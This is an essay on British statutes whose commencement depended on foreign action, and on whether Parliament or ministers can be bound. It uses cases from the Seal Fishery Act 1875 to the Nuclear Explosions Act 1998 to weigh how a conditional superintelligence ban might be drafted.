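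A government that is still not ready by a date fixed in an Act needs another Act to postpone it. Parliament does pass such Acts, as it did to postpone the boundary review. It would be easier to let both Houses extend the date by resolution, for a year at a time, after the minister had explained the delay. This would address Jogee's worry about an unsafe start without giving ministers an open-ended power to wait. Extensions could become routine, as they have for part of Canada's list, so the Act might also limit their number. Even a routine extension would require a minister to ask Parliament for it, whereas no minister has had to ask for more time for the Easter Act since 1928.

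The objection is weaker against a law that only forbids something. An offence can take effect before a large public service exists, if people can tell what it forbids and someone can enforce it. A ban on superintelligence would still need a workable definition and inspectors who understood the technology, but not a network of panels or clinics.

A backstop date, however, suits a ban meant to wait for other countries badly, because it would start Britain's ban even if nobody else had acted. A duty like the one in the 2011 Act is a closer model. Under such a duty, a minister "must" commence the ban once other states have passed theirs. The drafters would have to specify what counted as evidence that those states had done so and set a deadline for the commencement order. They would also have to ensure that no further step depended on a minister's goodwill, since Callaghan's government obeyed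 the 40 per cent rule to the letter and still did not hold the vote.

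## What happened to British laws that waited for other countries?

Parliament has several times passed a law that depended on other countries acting too. The closest in design to a superintelligence ban that waits for foreign bans is a Victorian Act about seal hunting. It could apply to British ships only when other sealing nations had made similar rules or were going to, and it took effect within eighteen months. The ban on nuclear explosions that Parliament passed in 1998 to go with a worldwide treaty is closer in subject, but neither the treaty nor the ban has come into force.

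The usual reason for waiting is that a country that restrains only its own people may lose the business to foreigners. *International Regulations of the Fisheries on the High Seas*, by the British fisheries inspector Fryer (1908), gives an example from Cornwall, where the fishermen had agreed not to fish on Sundays. Boats from the east coast of England then began using Cornish harbours and fishing on Sundays, and the Cornishmen rioted. An Act of Parliament could have kept the east-coast boats in port, but foreign boats worked the same waters and no British law could stop them. Fryer thought compulsion would be tolerable only if every country whose boats fished there agreed to it.

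### Seals: a condition that other countries met

In the 1870s ships from several northern European countries hunted seals around Jan Mayen, an island between Norway and Greenland. The King of Sweden and Norway warned in an 1876 ordinance that the hunt might exterminate the seals there. The remedy was a close season, which would make hunting illegal each year until the pups could fend for themselves.

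The Seal Fishery Act 1875 made it an offence for British subjects or ships to kill seals around Jan Mayen before a set day each year, but the offence applied nowhere until ministers obtained an Order in Council. Section 1 let them do so when "it appears to Her Majesty in Council" that the foreign states in the hunt "have made or will make" the "like provisions" for their own ships and subjects. The University of Oregon's *Treaty Concerning the Jan Mayen Seal Fishery* reprints the Act alongside several of the matching foreign laws.

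This is a true reciprocity condition, and its wording settled most of the questions that such a condition raises:

- British ministers judged whether the other states had done enough.
- The states that counted were those whose ships or subjects took part in the hunt. The Act did not name them.
- Foreign rules had to be similar to the British ones, but not identical.
- A law that a state was going to make could count, as well as one it had already made.
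- Ministers could still decline to act, because the Act only made it "lawful" for them to obtain an Order.

The Order could cover just part of the area. Ministers could alter or rescind it later, so Britain could reopen the hunt if another country went back on its rules. They had to lay the Order before both Houses, but neither House had to vote on it.

The *Seal Fishery Act, 1875* received Royal Assent on 14 June 1875, according to the Irish Statute Book. Thirteen months later, the MP Sir John Lubbock asked whether the close season would be ready for the following year. According to Hansard, Sir Charles Adderley, the minister responsible for trade, replied that the government had immediately contacted the three foreign governments concerned. Norway had passed a law, but Germany and the Netherlands had only prepared bills. He said nothing more could be done "until those countries establish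 the needed restrictions by law".

The government did not keep to Adderley's test, which was stricter than the Act's. Ministers obtained the British Order on 28 November 1876, six days before the German law and a month before the Dutch one, so they must have relied on the Act's words "will make".

| Country | Law | Order or ordinance applying the close season |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 14 June 1875 | 28 November 1876 |
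| Norway | 18 May 1876 | 28 October 1876 |
| Sweden | None separate | 30 November 1876 |
| Germany | 4 December 1876 | 29 March 1877 |
| Netherlands | 31 December 1876 | 5 February 1877 |
| Russia | December 1878 | None separate |

The agreed opening date was 3 April each year. By 3 April 1877, every country in the table except Russia had its rules in place, Germany with five days to spare. Adderley had not counted Russia among the governments concerned, and its absence did not delay the others. If the Act had named Russia, British ships might have kept killing seals early in the season for another two years. Penalties also differed, with fines of up to 10,000 kronor in Norway and 3,000 florins in the Netherlands, but nobody seems to have argued that this made the laws too different.

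The phrase "will make" also allowed one country to legislate before the others had finished. If each had waited for all the others, none could have started. Britain took a small risk that Germany or the Netherlands would not follow through, but it could have rescinded the Order if either had failed to do so.

Fryer wrote thirty years later that people believed the number of seals had risen considerably. That is weak evidence, since he gave no count, but the scheme did last, and Parliament was still updating the Act's penalty in 1993. Fryer also explained why governments could agree about seals when they seldom agreed about fish. Overfishing at sea was hard to prove, but observers could watch seals at the critical times of their lives and count them fairly well, which made it easy to convince each government that it needed the others to stop.

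### A fisheries convention that France never completed

Seven years before the seal Act, Parliament tried a different arrangement, which failed. In November 1867 Britain and France signed a convention on fishing in the seas between them. It set a close season for oysters, required boats to carry numbers and lights, and let each country's fishermen sell their catch in the other's ports. The Sea Fisheries Act 1868 was meant to give the convention legal force in Britain.

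The condition was in the convention, which Parliament printed as a schedule to the Act, *An Act to carry into effect a Convention*. Under Article 39, once Parliament had legislated, the convention would start on "a day to be then fixed upon by the two High Contracting Parties", so British ministers could not fix the day alone. Section 17 of the Act also kept the article on selling fish out of force until a day named in the London Gazette, the government's official newspaper. Stephen Cave, who had helped negotiate the convention and introduced the bill, told MPs in February 1868 that France still charged a duty on foreign fish, although the French negotiators hoped to see it removed (Hansard, February 1868).

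The two governments never put the whole convention into operation. In July 1869 an MP complained that English boats were dredging for oysters during the new close season. According to Hansard, John Bright, the trade minister, replied that the convention was not yet in operation because the French government was "not yet in a position to fix the day". Three years later, Hansard records, another minister told the Commons that it had "never yet been brought into operation". He added that French fishermen could already sell their catch in English ports. France therefore already had one of the convention's benefits, which may have made it less eager to bring the rest into operation.

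Historians of the convention disagree about what France failed to do. Fryer believed that France never ratified the convention. Daggett (1934), in *The Regulation of Maritime Fisheries by Treaty*, wrote that France never passed the legislation it needed. Daggett's account fits the record better, because UK Parliament's *Convention between Great Britain and France, relative to Fisheries in the Seas* records that both countries ratified it in December 1867. The same entry dates the convention's entry into force to 13 July 1868, the day the British Act received Royal Assent, but the ministers' answers show that this is wrong.

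The delay did some damage in Britain. The 1839 convention was supposed to remain in force until the 1867 convention replaced it. But in 1868 Parliament repealed the 1843 Act that gave the 1839 convention legal force, apparently expecting the replacement to start soon. Nine years later a minister, Edward Stanhope, told Parliament that "difficulties have arisen" and that the government wanted to revive the 1843 Act temporarily, according to Hansard. The *Sea Fisheries Act 1883* still kept the 1843 Act in force until the 1867 convention came into operation or a later agreement replaced it. A new ban that waits for other countries could cause the same trouble if it repealed existing safeguards when it passed rather than when it took effect.

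Other parts of the 1868 Act worked. The Edinburgh Gazette for February 1869 printed an Order in Council under its powers to register British fishing boats. Fryer reported in 1908 that the two countries kept up the new oyster season by renewing a special agreement every year. The government's text of the *Sea Fisheries Act 1868*, as it stood in 1991, has a note that the whole Act was in force from Royal Assent. An Act can therefore be in force while the international scheme at its centre is not. Parliament repealed the sections on the convention in 1964, according to the notes to jerseylaw.je's *Sea Fisheries Act 1868 Order in Council 1869*.

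### Warships: one treaty that started and one that did not

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington that limited the size and number of their largest warships. Britain could restrict its own navy by not ordering ships, but private shipyards also built for foreign customers. In July a minister told MPs that the government had no power to stop "any private citizen or firm building ships of any size" (Hansard, 1922). The bill that became the Treaties of Washington Act 1922 therefore made it illegal to build a warship in Britain, or to sell one to a foreign country, without a licence from the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy.

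This law did more than any other here to restrain a private industry that could sell a dangerous product abroad, yet it met little resistance. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, told the Lords in June that he had found "no note of dissent" in the country about the treaties, according to Hansard (1922). The bill's penalties ranged from a small fine for a technical breach to much heavier punishment for violating the treaty. Hansard (1922) also records an assurance that an Admiralty licence would not excuse a builder from the older law against supplying ships to countries at war.

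The bill's commencement clause did not mention the other four powers. In the text printed in Hansard (1922), the Act would start "on such day as may be fixed by Order of His Majesty in Council". Ministers could start the Act before the treaty took effect, on the same day, or never.

The Act received Royal Assent in July 1922, but the treaty could not take effect until all five powers had ratified it. The President of the United States ratified it in June 1923, and the powers deposited their ratifications on 17 August (*Foreign Relations of the United States*, 1922). The treaty took effect that day, thirteen months after the Act had passed. The treaty's limits lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it was leaving.

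The bill also covered a second Washington treaty, on submarines and poison gas, which never came into force because France did not ratify it. If an automatic trigger had required both treaties to be in force, shipyard licensing would never have started, even though the naval treaty that needed it was in operation. The open-ended power avoided this problem. Giving each part of the Act its own automatic trigger would also have avoided it, while keeping ministers out of the decision.

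### Antarctic mining: the plan changed while the Act waited

In June 1988 the countries that manage Antarctica under a 1959 treaty adopted a convention that would have allowed mining there under strict controls. Parliament passed the *Antarctic Minerals Act 1989* to match it. The Act began with a general prohibition and then made exceptions. Section 20 provided for the Act to start "on such day as the Secretary of State may by order appoint", and allowed different days for different purposes.

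The convention was already in trouble when the British Act received Royal Assent on 21 July 1989. On 22 May, the Australian Prime Minister, Bob Hawke, had announced that Australia opposed mining in Antarctica and would not sign, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. In practice the convention could not take effect without the countries that claimed territory in Antarctica, and Australia claimed more than any other. France, another claimant, joined Australia in pressing for stronger protection.

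They succeeded. In 1991 the same group of countries adopted the Madrid Protocol, which banned mining altogether. According to the Antarctic Legacy of South Africa, a historical archive, the minerals convention never entered into force because too few countries ratified it, particularly after the Protocol. Britain passed a new Act in 1994 to carry out the Protocol, and most of the 1989 Act lapsed when the new Act came into force.

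The official notes to the *Antarctic Minerals Act 1989* show that the repeal of sections 1 to 13 took effect on 1 November 1995, so most of the Act had already been repealed when it appeared on that month's list of uncommenced Acts. A later copy of the Act shows that some of the remaining provisions were still uncommenced in 2023.

The wait did no harm and was probably useful. If the Act had started on a backstop date, Britain would have had a licensing system for Antarctic mining just as other governments were agreeing to forbid it. But the British government had backed licensing, the weaker plan. A country that writes its law to match a draft international agreement may have to rewrite it if the agreement changes. The same could happen to a superintelligence ban that defines in detail what other states must prohibit.

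### The test-ban treaty and its list of 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, whether to test a weapon or for any other purpose. Each member must apply the ban to its own people and let international inspectors visit the site of a suspected test. Britain signed the treaty that September, and on 6 April 1998 Britain and France became the first nuclear-armed states to ratify it.

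Parliament had legislated just in time, as the *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998* received Royal Assent on 18 March (The Gazette, 1998). Under section 1 of the Act, anyone who knowingly causes "a nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" can go to prison for life. The section exempts a nuclear weapon explosion in the course of an armed conflict.

Under the commencement clause, section 15, the *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998* starts "on such day as the Secretary of State may appoint". The clause mentions neither the treaty nor any other country. The treaty appears in the Act's long title, the formal description at its head, which states that the Act's purpose is to enable certain provisions of the treaty to be given effect.

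No minister has appointed a day for the *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998* to come into force. The government's website still labelled sections 12 and 15 "prospective" in August 2026. Section 15 is the commencement clause and, unlike most such clauses, did not take effect on the day of Royal Assent, but section 13 of the Interpretation Act would let a minister use it anyway.

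The Secretary of State could therefore start the ban without waiting for the treaty, but there is a practical reason not to. Section 15 refers to a single day for the whole Act and omits the usual words allowing different days for different purposes, so it seems a minister would have to start the offence and the rules on inspections together. There can be no inspections under the treaty until it is in force. A more flexible clause, like the one in the Antarctic Minerals Act, would have let ministers start the offence in 1998 and leave the inspections until later.

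The treaty has one of the strictest starting conditions of any modern agreement. Under Article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. They are the states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and, according to International Atomic Energy Agency lists, had nuclear power or research reactors. The aim was to include every country that might be able to build a bomb.

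Naming the states gave each of them a veto. Britain, Russia and China were among the states that insisted on a strict rule, because they wanted the treaty to bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes outside the existing treaties. India objected to a condition that pressured it to join, and blocked agreement at the Geneva conference that had drafted the text. Other governments then took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it with the rule unchanged.

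Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. The other nine have prevented the treaty from starting for three decades.

| Position in 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Russia |

The US Senate voted against ratification in October 1999. Russia withdrew its own ratification to put itself in the same position as the United States. A state can therefore withdraw its ratification while others are still waiting, and under this rule a ratification counts only if it is still in place when the last state ratifies.

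More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but the number of ratifications doesn't determine whether it comes into force. The treaty lets these countries hold conferences on how to bring it into force sooner, and they have met regularly since 1999. The conferences can encourage the missing states to ratify but cannot remove any state from the list of those that must.

Canada's equivalent Act, which the Canadian Senate rescued from repeal in December 2025, is waiting for the same nine states.

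#### What stops Britain from testing in the meantime

Britain has not tested a nuclear weapon since November 1991, more than six years before Parliament passed the ban. It carried out its last tests underground at the American test site in Nevada, and lost access when the United States stopped testing in 1992. Britain has no working test site of its own. Its weapons scientists rely on computer models and laboratory experiments.

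International law also restrains Britain. A 1963 treaty, which is in force, bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Britain has also ratified the 1996 treaty, so it must avoid acts that would defeat that treaty's purpose before it comes into force. This rule applies only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and a government that wanted to test could argue that thirty years is an undue delay.

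The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 already bans some of the same conduct. Under that Act, knowingly causing a nuclear weapon explosion is an offence punishable by life in prison, but a minister can authorise an act that would otherwise be an offence. The Act therefore covers terrorists and rogue scientists but leaves the government free to permit a test. The 1998 offence, which is still not in force, has no such exception for peacetime tests, so it would do more than the 2001 Act to stop a British government from changing its mind about testing.

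Although the Act is dormant, Britain is still restrained from testing, mainly by policy, cost and the lack of a site. Such restraints would offer much less reassurance while a superintelligence ban waited to take effect, because a country with private AI companies and large data centres would already have much of what it needed to break the ban.

### Rwanda and Diego Garcia: treaties with one partner

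The Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024 shows how quickly a foreign condition can be met when it depends on one willing government. After the Supreme Court ruled that Rwanda was not a safe place to send asylum seekers, Rishi Sunak's government responded with a treaty, in which Rwanda promised them better protection, and with the Act, which required officials and courts to treat Rwanda as safe.

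Section 9 of the Act brought it into force automatically "on the day on which the Rwanda Treaty enters into force". No British minister had to make a commencement order, but ministers could still delay the Act, because the treaty could start only when both governments had confirmed that they were ready. The House of Lords voted in January 2024 that Britain should not ratify the treaty until the promised safeguards were working. The vote did not bind the government, which ratified it anyway. The Act received Royal Assent on 25 April 2024, and both the treaty and the Act came into force that day.

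The automatic trigger was of little use. Labour won the election that July and dropped the plan before the government had removed anyone to Rwanda by force. The new ministers could not take the Act out of force by themselves, but it only governed how officials regarded Rwanda when deciding whether to send someone there, and the government stopped making those decisions. Parliament repealed the Act in December 2025. An automatic trigger can bring a law into force when a minister would rather not start it, but it cannot make a government organise the flights that the law depends on.

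The Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill has a similar trigger. Its main provisions, including the end of British sovereignty over the Chagos Islands, would take effect when a treaty with Mauritius entered into force. Britain signed the treaty in May 2025, agreeing to hand the islands to Mauritius and lease back the largest, Diego Garcia, which has an American and British military base.

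Formally, this depended only on Britain and Mauritius, but the government had always said that it wanted American support, and President Trump turned against the deal in January 2026. Ministers withdrew the bill from its next debate in the Lords. In April, as the parliamentary session was running out, they shelved it, and it had not become law. American opposition was enough to stop the bill, much as the churches stopped the Easter Act without having a veto.

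### Why some laws started and others did not

| Law | Trigger | Who decided | Wait after Royal Assent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Fisheries Act 1868 (convention) | A day fixed by Britain and France | Both governments | 96 years | Never fully in operation; repealed in 1964 |
| Seal Fishery Act 1875 | Other sealing states "have made or will make" similar rules | British ministers | 17 months | Close season applied from 1877 |
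| Treaties of Washington Act 1922 | A day fixed by Order in Council | British ministers | 13 months until the naval treaty took effect | One treaty came into force, the other never did |
| Antarctic Minerals Act 1989 | A day appointed by order | A British minister | 6 years | Never in force; mostly repealed in 1995 |
| Nuclear Explosions Act 1998 | A day appointed by order | A British minister | 28 years so far | Dormant |
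| Safety of Rwanda Act 2024 | The treaty's entry into force | Both governments, by completing the treaty | None | In force at once; abandoned after ten weeks, later repealed |
| Diego Garcia bill | The treaty's entry into force | Both governments, with American opposition decisive | Did not receive Assent | Shelved in April 2026 |

Seven laws are too few to give a success rate, and they are not a random sample. An Act that starts on the same day as its treaty attracts little attention, so it is harder to find than one that has been waiting since 1998. The table therefore probably makes failure look more common than it is.

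The wording of the commencement clauses does little to explain why the laws of 1922, 1989 and 1998 had different results. The clauses are almost the same, since each lets the government choose the day and none mentions a foreign state. The results differed because five naval powers ratified the treaty behind the 1922 law, Australia and France abandoned the one behind the 1989 law, and nine states have held up the one behind the 1998 law. None of these laws is known to have failed because a British minister refused to start it after the other countries had done their part. Domestic laws have a much worse record in that respect. Ministers held back the care cap and the press costs rule for reasons of their own.

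The number of states with a veto mattered a great deal. For the Rwanda scheme, Britain needed only one partner, which it was paying. The seal Act needed the agreement of a few governments, and ministers could overlook one government's delay. The test-ban treaty needs all 44 listed states to ratify it, including several that regard one another as enemies. But an agreement that needs only a few states can still fail, as the convention of 1867 did because of France alone.

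The countries' interests mattered at least as much. Every sealing nation stood to lose its hunt if the others carried on, and none gained much by holding out once its neighbours had agreed. Some of the states missing from the test-ban treaty want to keep the option of testing, and others will not give it up before a rival does. A ban on superintelligence would probably be more like the test ban, since a country that stayed outside could hope to gain a lasting lead. The choice of which foreign states must act first would therefore be one of the most important decisions in the British Act.

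In this group, the foreign condition was met within a year and a half or not at all. This may be a coincidence, since the sample is so small, but there is a plausible reason for it. Governments negotiate such schemes together and tend to act while the ministers who agreed them are still in office. Later governments have other priorities, and the plan itself may change, as it did in Antarctica. The drafters of a conditional ban could therefore expect that its condition, if met at all, would probably be met early, and they would need to decide in advance what should happen if too few other countries had passed laws after two or three years.

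## Can Parliament bind later Parliaments and governments?

A British ban that waited for other countries might still not be in force after the next election, or after several. A new majority in Parliament that disliked the ban could repeal it, or a new government could decline to act on it. The maxim that no Parliament can bind its successors applies only to Parliament, though people often discuss both dangers under it. A government cannot repeal an Act, and once an Act is in force, ministers must obey it until Parliament changes it.

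### Why an Act cannot protect itself from repeal

The rule that Parliament cannot bind a later Parliament is part of parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that Parliament can make or repeal any law. The Victorian lawyer A. V. Dicey gave the classic definition in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, writing that Parliament has "the right to make or unmake any law whatever" and that English law gives nobody else a right to set its legislation aside. If an Act could prevent its own repeal, the next Parliament could not unmake that law.

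Two slum clearance cases in the 1930s tested whether Parliament could bind its successors. The Acquisition of Land (Assessment of Compensation) Act 1919 set out how much public bodies had to pay when they took land compulsorily. Section 7(1) provided that inconsistent provisions in other Acts authorising the taking of land "shall cease to have or shall not have effect". The Housing Act 1925 then set less generous rules for slum property. Owners argued that section 7(1) overrode the 1925 rules, because "shall not have effect" must refer to later Acts.

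In *Vauxhall Estates Ltd v Liverpool Corporation* (1932), Mr Justice Avory said he would hold that an Act cannot protect its own rules against a later one. Under the doctrine of implied repeal, a later Act repeals an earlier one as far as they conflict, even if it doesn't mention the earlier Act.

The Court of Appeal agreed two years later in *Ellen Street Estates Ltd v Minister of Health*. According to London Law Map's 2014 account of the case, it concerned leases in two streets in Stepney, east London, where the minister had first attempted a compulsory purchase in 1920. Lord Justice Scrutton called the owners' argument "absolutely contrary" to Parliament's power to alter earlier Acts. Lord Justice Maugham added that Parliament could not "bind itself as to the form of subsequent legislation".

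Maugham went further than he needed to. The 1919 Act was meant to prevail over whatever later Parliaments passed, and did not require them to follow a special procedure or use special words. His remark therefore did not settle what would happen if an Act left Parliament free to repeal it but made repeal more difficult.

### Could Parliament make repeal harder?

Supporters of the "manner and form" theory think Parliament can bind later Parliaments to a special procedure for repealing a law, such as a referendum or a two-thirds majority, but can never put the law beyond repeal. Courts currently recognise an Act by a rule that normally requires the consent of the Commons, the Lords and the monarch. If Parliament can change that rule, a repeal bill that skipped the required referendum would not be an Act, and judges could ignore it.

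The "manner and form" theory takes its name from a British Act of 1865 on colonial legislatures. In 1929 New South Wales required a referendum before its upper house could be abolished. A new government tried to abolish the house without one, and the courts stopped it. Zhou argues in *Revisiting the 'Manner and Form' Theory of Parliamentary Sovereignty* that Commonwealth cases of this kind would also apply to a legislature with Westminster's characteristics. But the 1865 Act obliged New South Wales to follow its own procedural rules, and no higher legislature has imposed such an obligation on Westminster.

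The theory's best support in Britain comes from the House of Lords' decision in *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005). Under the Parliament Act 1911, a bill that the Commons had passed in three successive sessions could become law without the Lords' consent. The Parliament Act 1949 reduced this to two sessions, and the Commons used the procedure to pass the Hunting Act 2004, which banned most hunting of wild mammals with dogs. Supporters of hunting argued that the 1949 Act was invalid because it, too, had been passed without the Lords' consent.

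All nine Law Lords rejected the challenge. Baroness Hale suggested that if Parliament could remove the need for the House of Lords' consent, it might also be able to require a larger majority or a referendum for certain laws. Lord Steyn thought Parliament could require two-thirds majorities for particular purposes. Zhou argues that most of the judges accepted the manner and form theory, explicitly or implicitly.

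The case is weak support for this view, because nobody had asked the court whether Parliament could make legislating harder. The 1911 Act created an easier route for passing legislation and left the ordinary one open. An Act that required a referendum would have to close the ordinary route, which Scrutton and Maugham thought impossible.

Lord Hope also remarked it was no longer right to say that Parliament's freedom to legislate "admits of no qualification whatever". He and Lord Steyn were thinking of extreme laws that attacked the rule of law, such as an Act abolishing judicial review. An Act repealing a ban on a technology would not be that kind of law.

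At least one clause already in law could test whether Parliament can bind its successors. Since 2016, the Scotland Act 1998 has declared that the Scottish Parliament is not to be abolished unless the people of Scotland agree in a referendum. No court has had to decide what would happen if Westminster abolished it without a referendum.

### Bananas and constitutional statutes

The courts do give some Acts a more modest protection, which began with a case about weights and measures. In July 2000 Steven Thoburn, a greengrocer in Sunderland, sold bananas at 25p a pound, using scales that did not measure in metric units. He and four other traders had broken rules that ministers had made to carry out European law.

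Ministers had made the main rules under the European Communities Act 1972. The traders' barrister pointed out that the Weights and Measures Act 1985, as originally passed, had allowed traders to use pounds or kilograms. He argued that the 1985 Act, as the later Act, had impliedly repealed the ministers' power to make metric units compulsory.

Lord Justice Laws gave the main judgment in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), a Queen's Bench Division case. He found no conflict between the two Acts, because a power to amend later laws is consistent with the laws it may amend. That settled the argument, but he also divided Acts into "ordinary" and "constitutional" statutes. A constitutional statute either governs the relationship between citizen and state in some general way, or enlarges or reduces fundamental rights. His examples included Magna Carta, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the 1972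 Act itself. Parliament can repeal such an Act only with express words, or with words so specific that they leave no doubt that it meant to do so.

Laws rejected any stronger protection. Sunderland's barrister had argued that European law had entrenched itself in Britain when Parliament accepted it in 1972. Laws replied that Parliament could neither forbid repeal of the 1972 Act nor lay down the "manner and form" of later legislation. Parliament has since shown that he was right about express repeal. It repealed the 1972 Act by an ordinary Act passed in 2018, without a special majority.

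Commentators disagree about how firmly the courts have adopted his two classes of statute. *A Tale of Two Supremacies* (2003) treats his remarks as obiter dicta, comments that were not necessary to the decision and do not bind later courts. *Constitutional Statutes*, a later article, replies that judges, legislators and ministers have come to accept the idea. But the legal commentator Green (2023) writes that the Supreme Court was "unimpressed" by an argument based on *Thoburn* in a 2023 case about the Acts of Union and trade with Northern Ireland.

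The dispute matters little for a superintelligence ban. A criminal offence that restricts a few companies probably does not qualify as constitutional, and even if it did, a government could still repeal it by naming it in the repealing Act. Implied repeal is a real risk for obscure rules about compensation or weights, but Parliament is unlikely to repeal a famous ban by accident.

### Why ministers have less freedom than Parliament

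In the 1680s James II issued royal declarations, without Parliament's consent, suspending laws that penalised Catholics and Protestant dissenters. After he fled, Parliament declared in the Bill of Rights 1689 that the "pretended power of suspending of laws" by royal authority without its consent was illegal. Ministers now exercise most of the Crown's powers, so the rule applies to them. Even a government that won an election by promising to repeal an Act has to obey it until the repeal takes effect.

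The best modern example comes from New Zealand, which inherited the Bill of Rights. Robert Muldoon became Prime Minister in December 1975 after promising to end a compulsory pension scheme. He announced that contributions would stop at once and that Parliament would repeal the scheme later. A public servant named Fitzgerald sued him. In 1976 the Chief Justice declared that Muldoon had broken the 1689 rule, even though he had a majority and Parliament was expected to repeal the scheme. The judge did not intervene in the scheme's administration for six months, to give Parliament time to legislate.

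This rule does not cover uncommenced provisions. A minister who declines to appoint a day is not suspending a law, because Parliament has left the minister to decide when the law will start. There are few limits on that decision apart from the review duty.

Even an Act in force binds ministers only as far as its wording requires. The Rwanda Act, for example, did not oblige ministers to send anyone to Rwanda. A superintelligence ban would forbid companies to do certain things, and a government that opposed the ban could not give them permission unless the Act allowed exemptions. But the government could still cut the inspectors' budget, so if the Act created an offence without requiring inspections, much of its enforcement would depend on whether the government was willing to enforce it.

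### An election law that held back a Prime Minister

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 shows that the same law can affect a government and a Parliament very differently. The Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition passed it partly so that neither party could surprise the other with an early election. It set general elections five years apart. An early election required either the votes of two-thirds of all MPs or a vote of no confidence that the Commons did not reverse within 14 days.

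Theresa May easily won the two-thirds majority required by the Fixed-term Parliaments Act in 2017, when MPs voted for an early election by 522 to 13, according to the House of Commons Library. She had also considered a short bill to set the Act aside, according to the Institute for Government. Boris Johnson, who had no majority, needed such a bill after he asked for an early election three times in September and October 2019 and failed each time to get two-thirds.

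His government then introduced a bill whose main provision was a single sentence. An LSE blog post quotes its opening: "An early parliamentary general election is to take place on 12 December 2019". MPs passed the bill by 438 to 20, and it became law on 31 October. Because Labour had agreed to an election before the vote, more than two-thirds of all MPs supported the bill, but as a bill it needed only a simple majority.

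The 2011 Act therefore restrained the government for about eight weeks, at the height of the crisis over leaving the European Union, and never restrained Parliament. A parliamentary committee report concluded that a Prime Minister who could muster a majority for an early election was "not encumbered" by the Act. Parliament repealed it in 2022.

None of this disproves the manner and form theory. The 2011 Act required a two-thirds majority for a motion in the Commons, but not for amending or repealing the Act itself. It could have included a clause requiring that too, and judges would then have had to decide whether the clause worked.

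### An aid target that nobody can enforce

The *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015*, in force since June 2015, looks stricter than the election law. Section 1 makes it "the duty of the Secretary of State to ensure" that Britain spends 0.7% of its gross national income on foreign aid every year. Britain has missed the target every year since 2021, under Conservative and Labour governments, and Parliament has not repealed or reduced the duty.

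Ministers can do this because of sections 2 and 3. If Britain misses the target, section 2 requires the minister to lay a statement before Parliament explaining why. The minister may refer to the economy, the public finances or events abroad, and must describe any steps taken to meet the target the following year. Under section 3, this statement is the "only means of securing accountability" and missing the target does not make anything unlawful, so a charity that went to court would get no remedy.

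Parliament was warned in 2010, when a Commons committee examined a nearly identical draft and objected that it would give the government "an easy excuse" (Fox 2025, *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target*). At the bill's committee stage in the Commons, MPs agreed to both clauses in five minutes. All three main parties supported the target, so few members asked what would happen if a government stopped supporting it.

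In November 2020, after the pandemic had damaged the public finances, Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, announced a temporary cut to 0.5%. He and the Foreign Secretary initially said they intended to look at changing the law, but by March 2021 ministers had decided they did not need to. Lord Garnier, a former law officer, objected that the government could not "deliberately aim off" a target it had a legal duty to meet.

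Garnier's argument fits section 1, since a duty to ensure something is hard to reconcile with a plan to fail. But section 3 seems to have been written with such a plan in mind, because it protects ministers when the duty "has not been, or will or may not be, complied with", which covers a failure they know about in advance. In any case, section 3 leaves little for a court to decide.

In July 2021 MPs passed, by 35 votes, a motion with no legal force that would restore the target only once the government was no longer borrowing for day-to-day spending and underlying debt was falling. The next day Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, asked whether it was consistent with parliamentary sovereignty for ministers to suspend a statutory duty by making a statement. Fox observes that the answer appeared to be yes, provided enough MPs accepted it.

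Labour promised in 2024 to restore the target when the public finances allowed, then decided in February 2025 to cut aid to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. Provisional spending for 2025 was 0.43%, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Statistics on International Development* (2026). The minister formally explained the 2024 shortfall by citing the two conditions from 2021, and added that on current forecasts they would not be met before the next election (UK Parliament, *0.7 per cent of GNI on ODA target 2024*, 2025).

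Mitchell and Mannering calculate in *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* that the government is on course to miss even the 0.3% target by £412 million in 2027. Asked about this in November 2026, a minister replied that the government had fixed its aid budgets in cash terms, so the share could end up above or below 0.3% in any year (UK Parliament, *Development Aid*, 2026).

The main difference between the two Acts was whether they gave other people the power to stop the government. Johnson could not hold an election without votes that the opposition controlled, whereas an aid minister can miss the target without anyone's agreement. If a bill to ban superintelligence contained a duty, the ban's supporters would need to check whether anyone could enforce it.

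### What a ratified treaty adds

A treaty binds the state, so a government that takes office after an election inherits the treaties its predecessors ratified. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state must perform its treaties in good faith and cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking them.

A treaty has much less force in British courts. Laws quoted an earlier judge, Lord Templeman, who explained that the government may "negotiate, conclude, construe, observe, breach, repudiate or terminate a treaty", but only Parliament can change the law. If ministers could create offences or remove rights by signing treaties, they could bypass Parliament. Judges therefore enforce a treaty only to the extent that an Act has made it part of domestic law.

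An Act that gives effect to a treaty is usually no harder to repeal than any other. In a 1961 tax case, companies relied on an exemption that Britain had agreed with Ireland and enacted in 1952. A 1955 tax Act contradicted the exemption, and the House of Lords applied the later Act. Courts try to read an unclear Act in a way that keeps Britain's international promises, but they will not disregard plain words.

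If Britain ratified a treaty that required each member to ban superintelligence, Parliament could still repeal the British ban, and British judges would accept the repeal. But Britain would be in breach of the treaty unless it had left first. A minister who refused to bring the ban into force would also put Britain in breach, although no British court could order commencement on that ground. This is one reason British governments usually pass the necessary law before they ratify, as they did with the nuclear test ban treaty in 1998.

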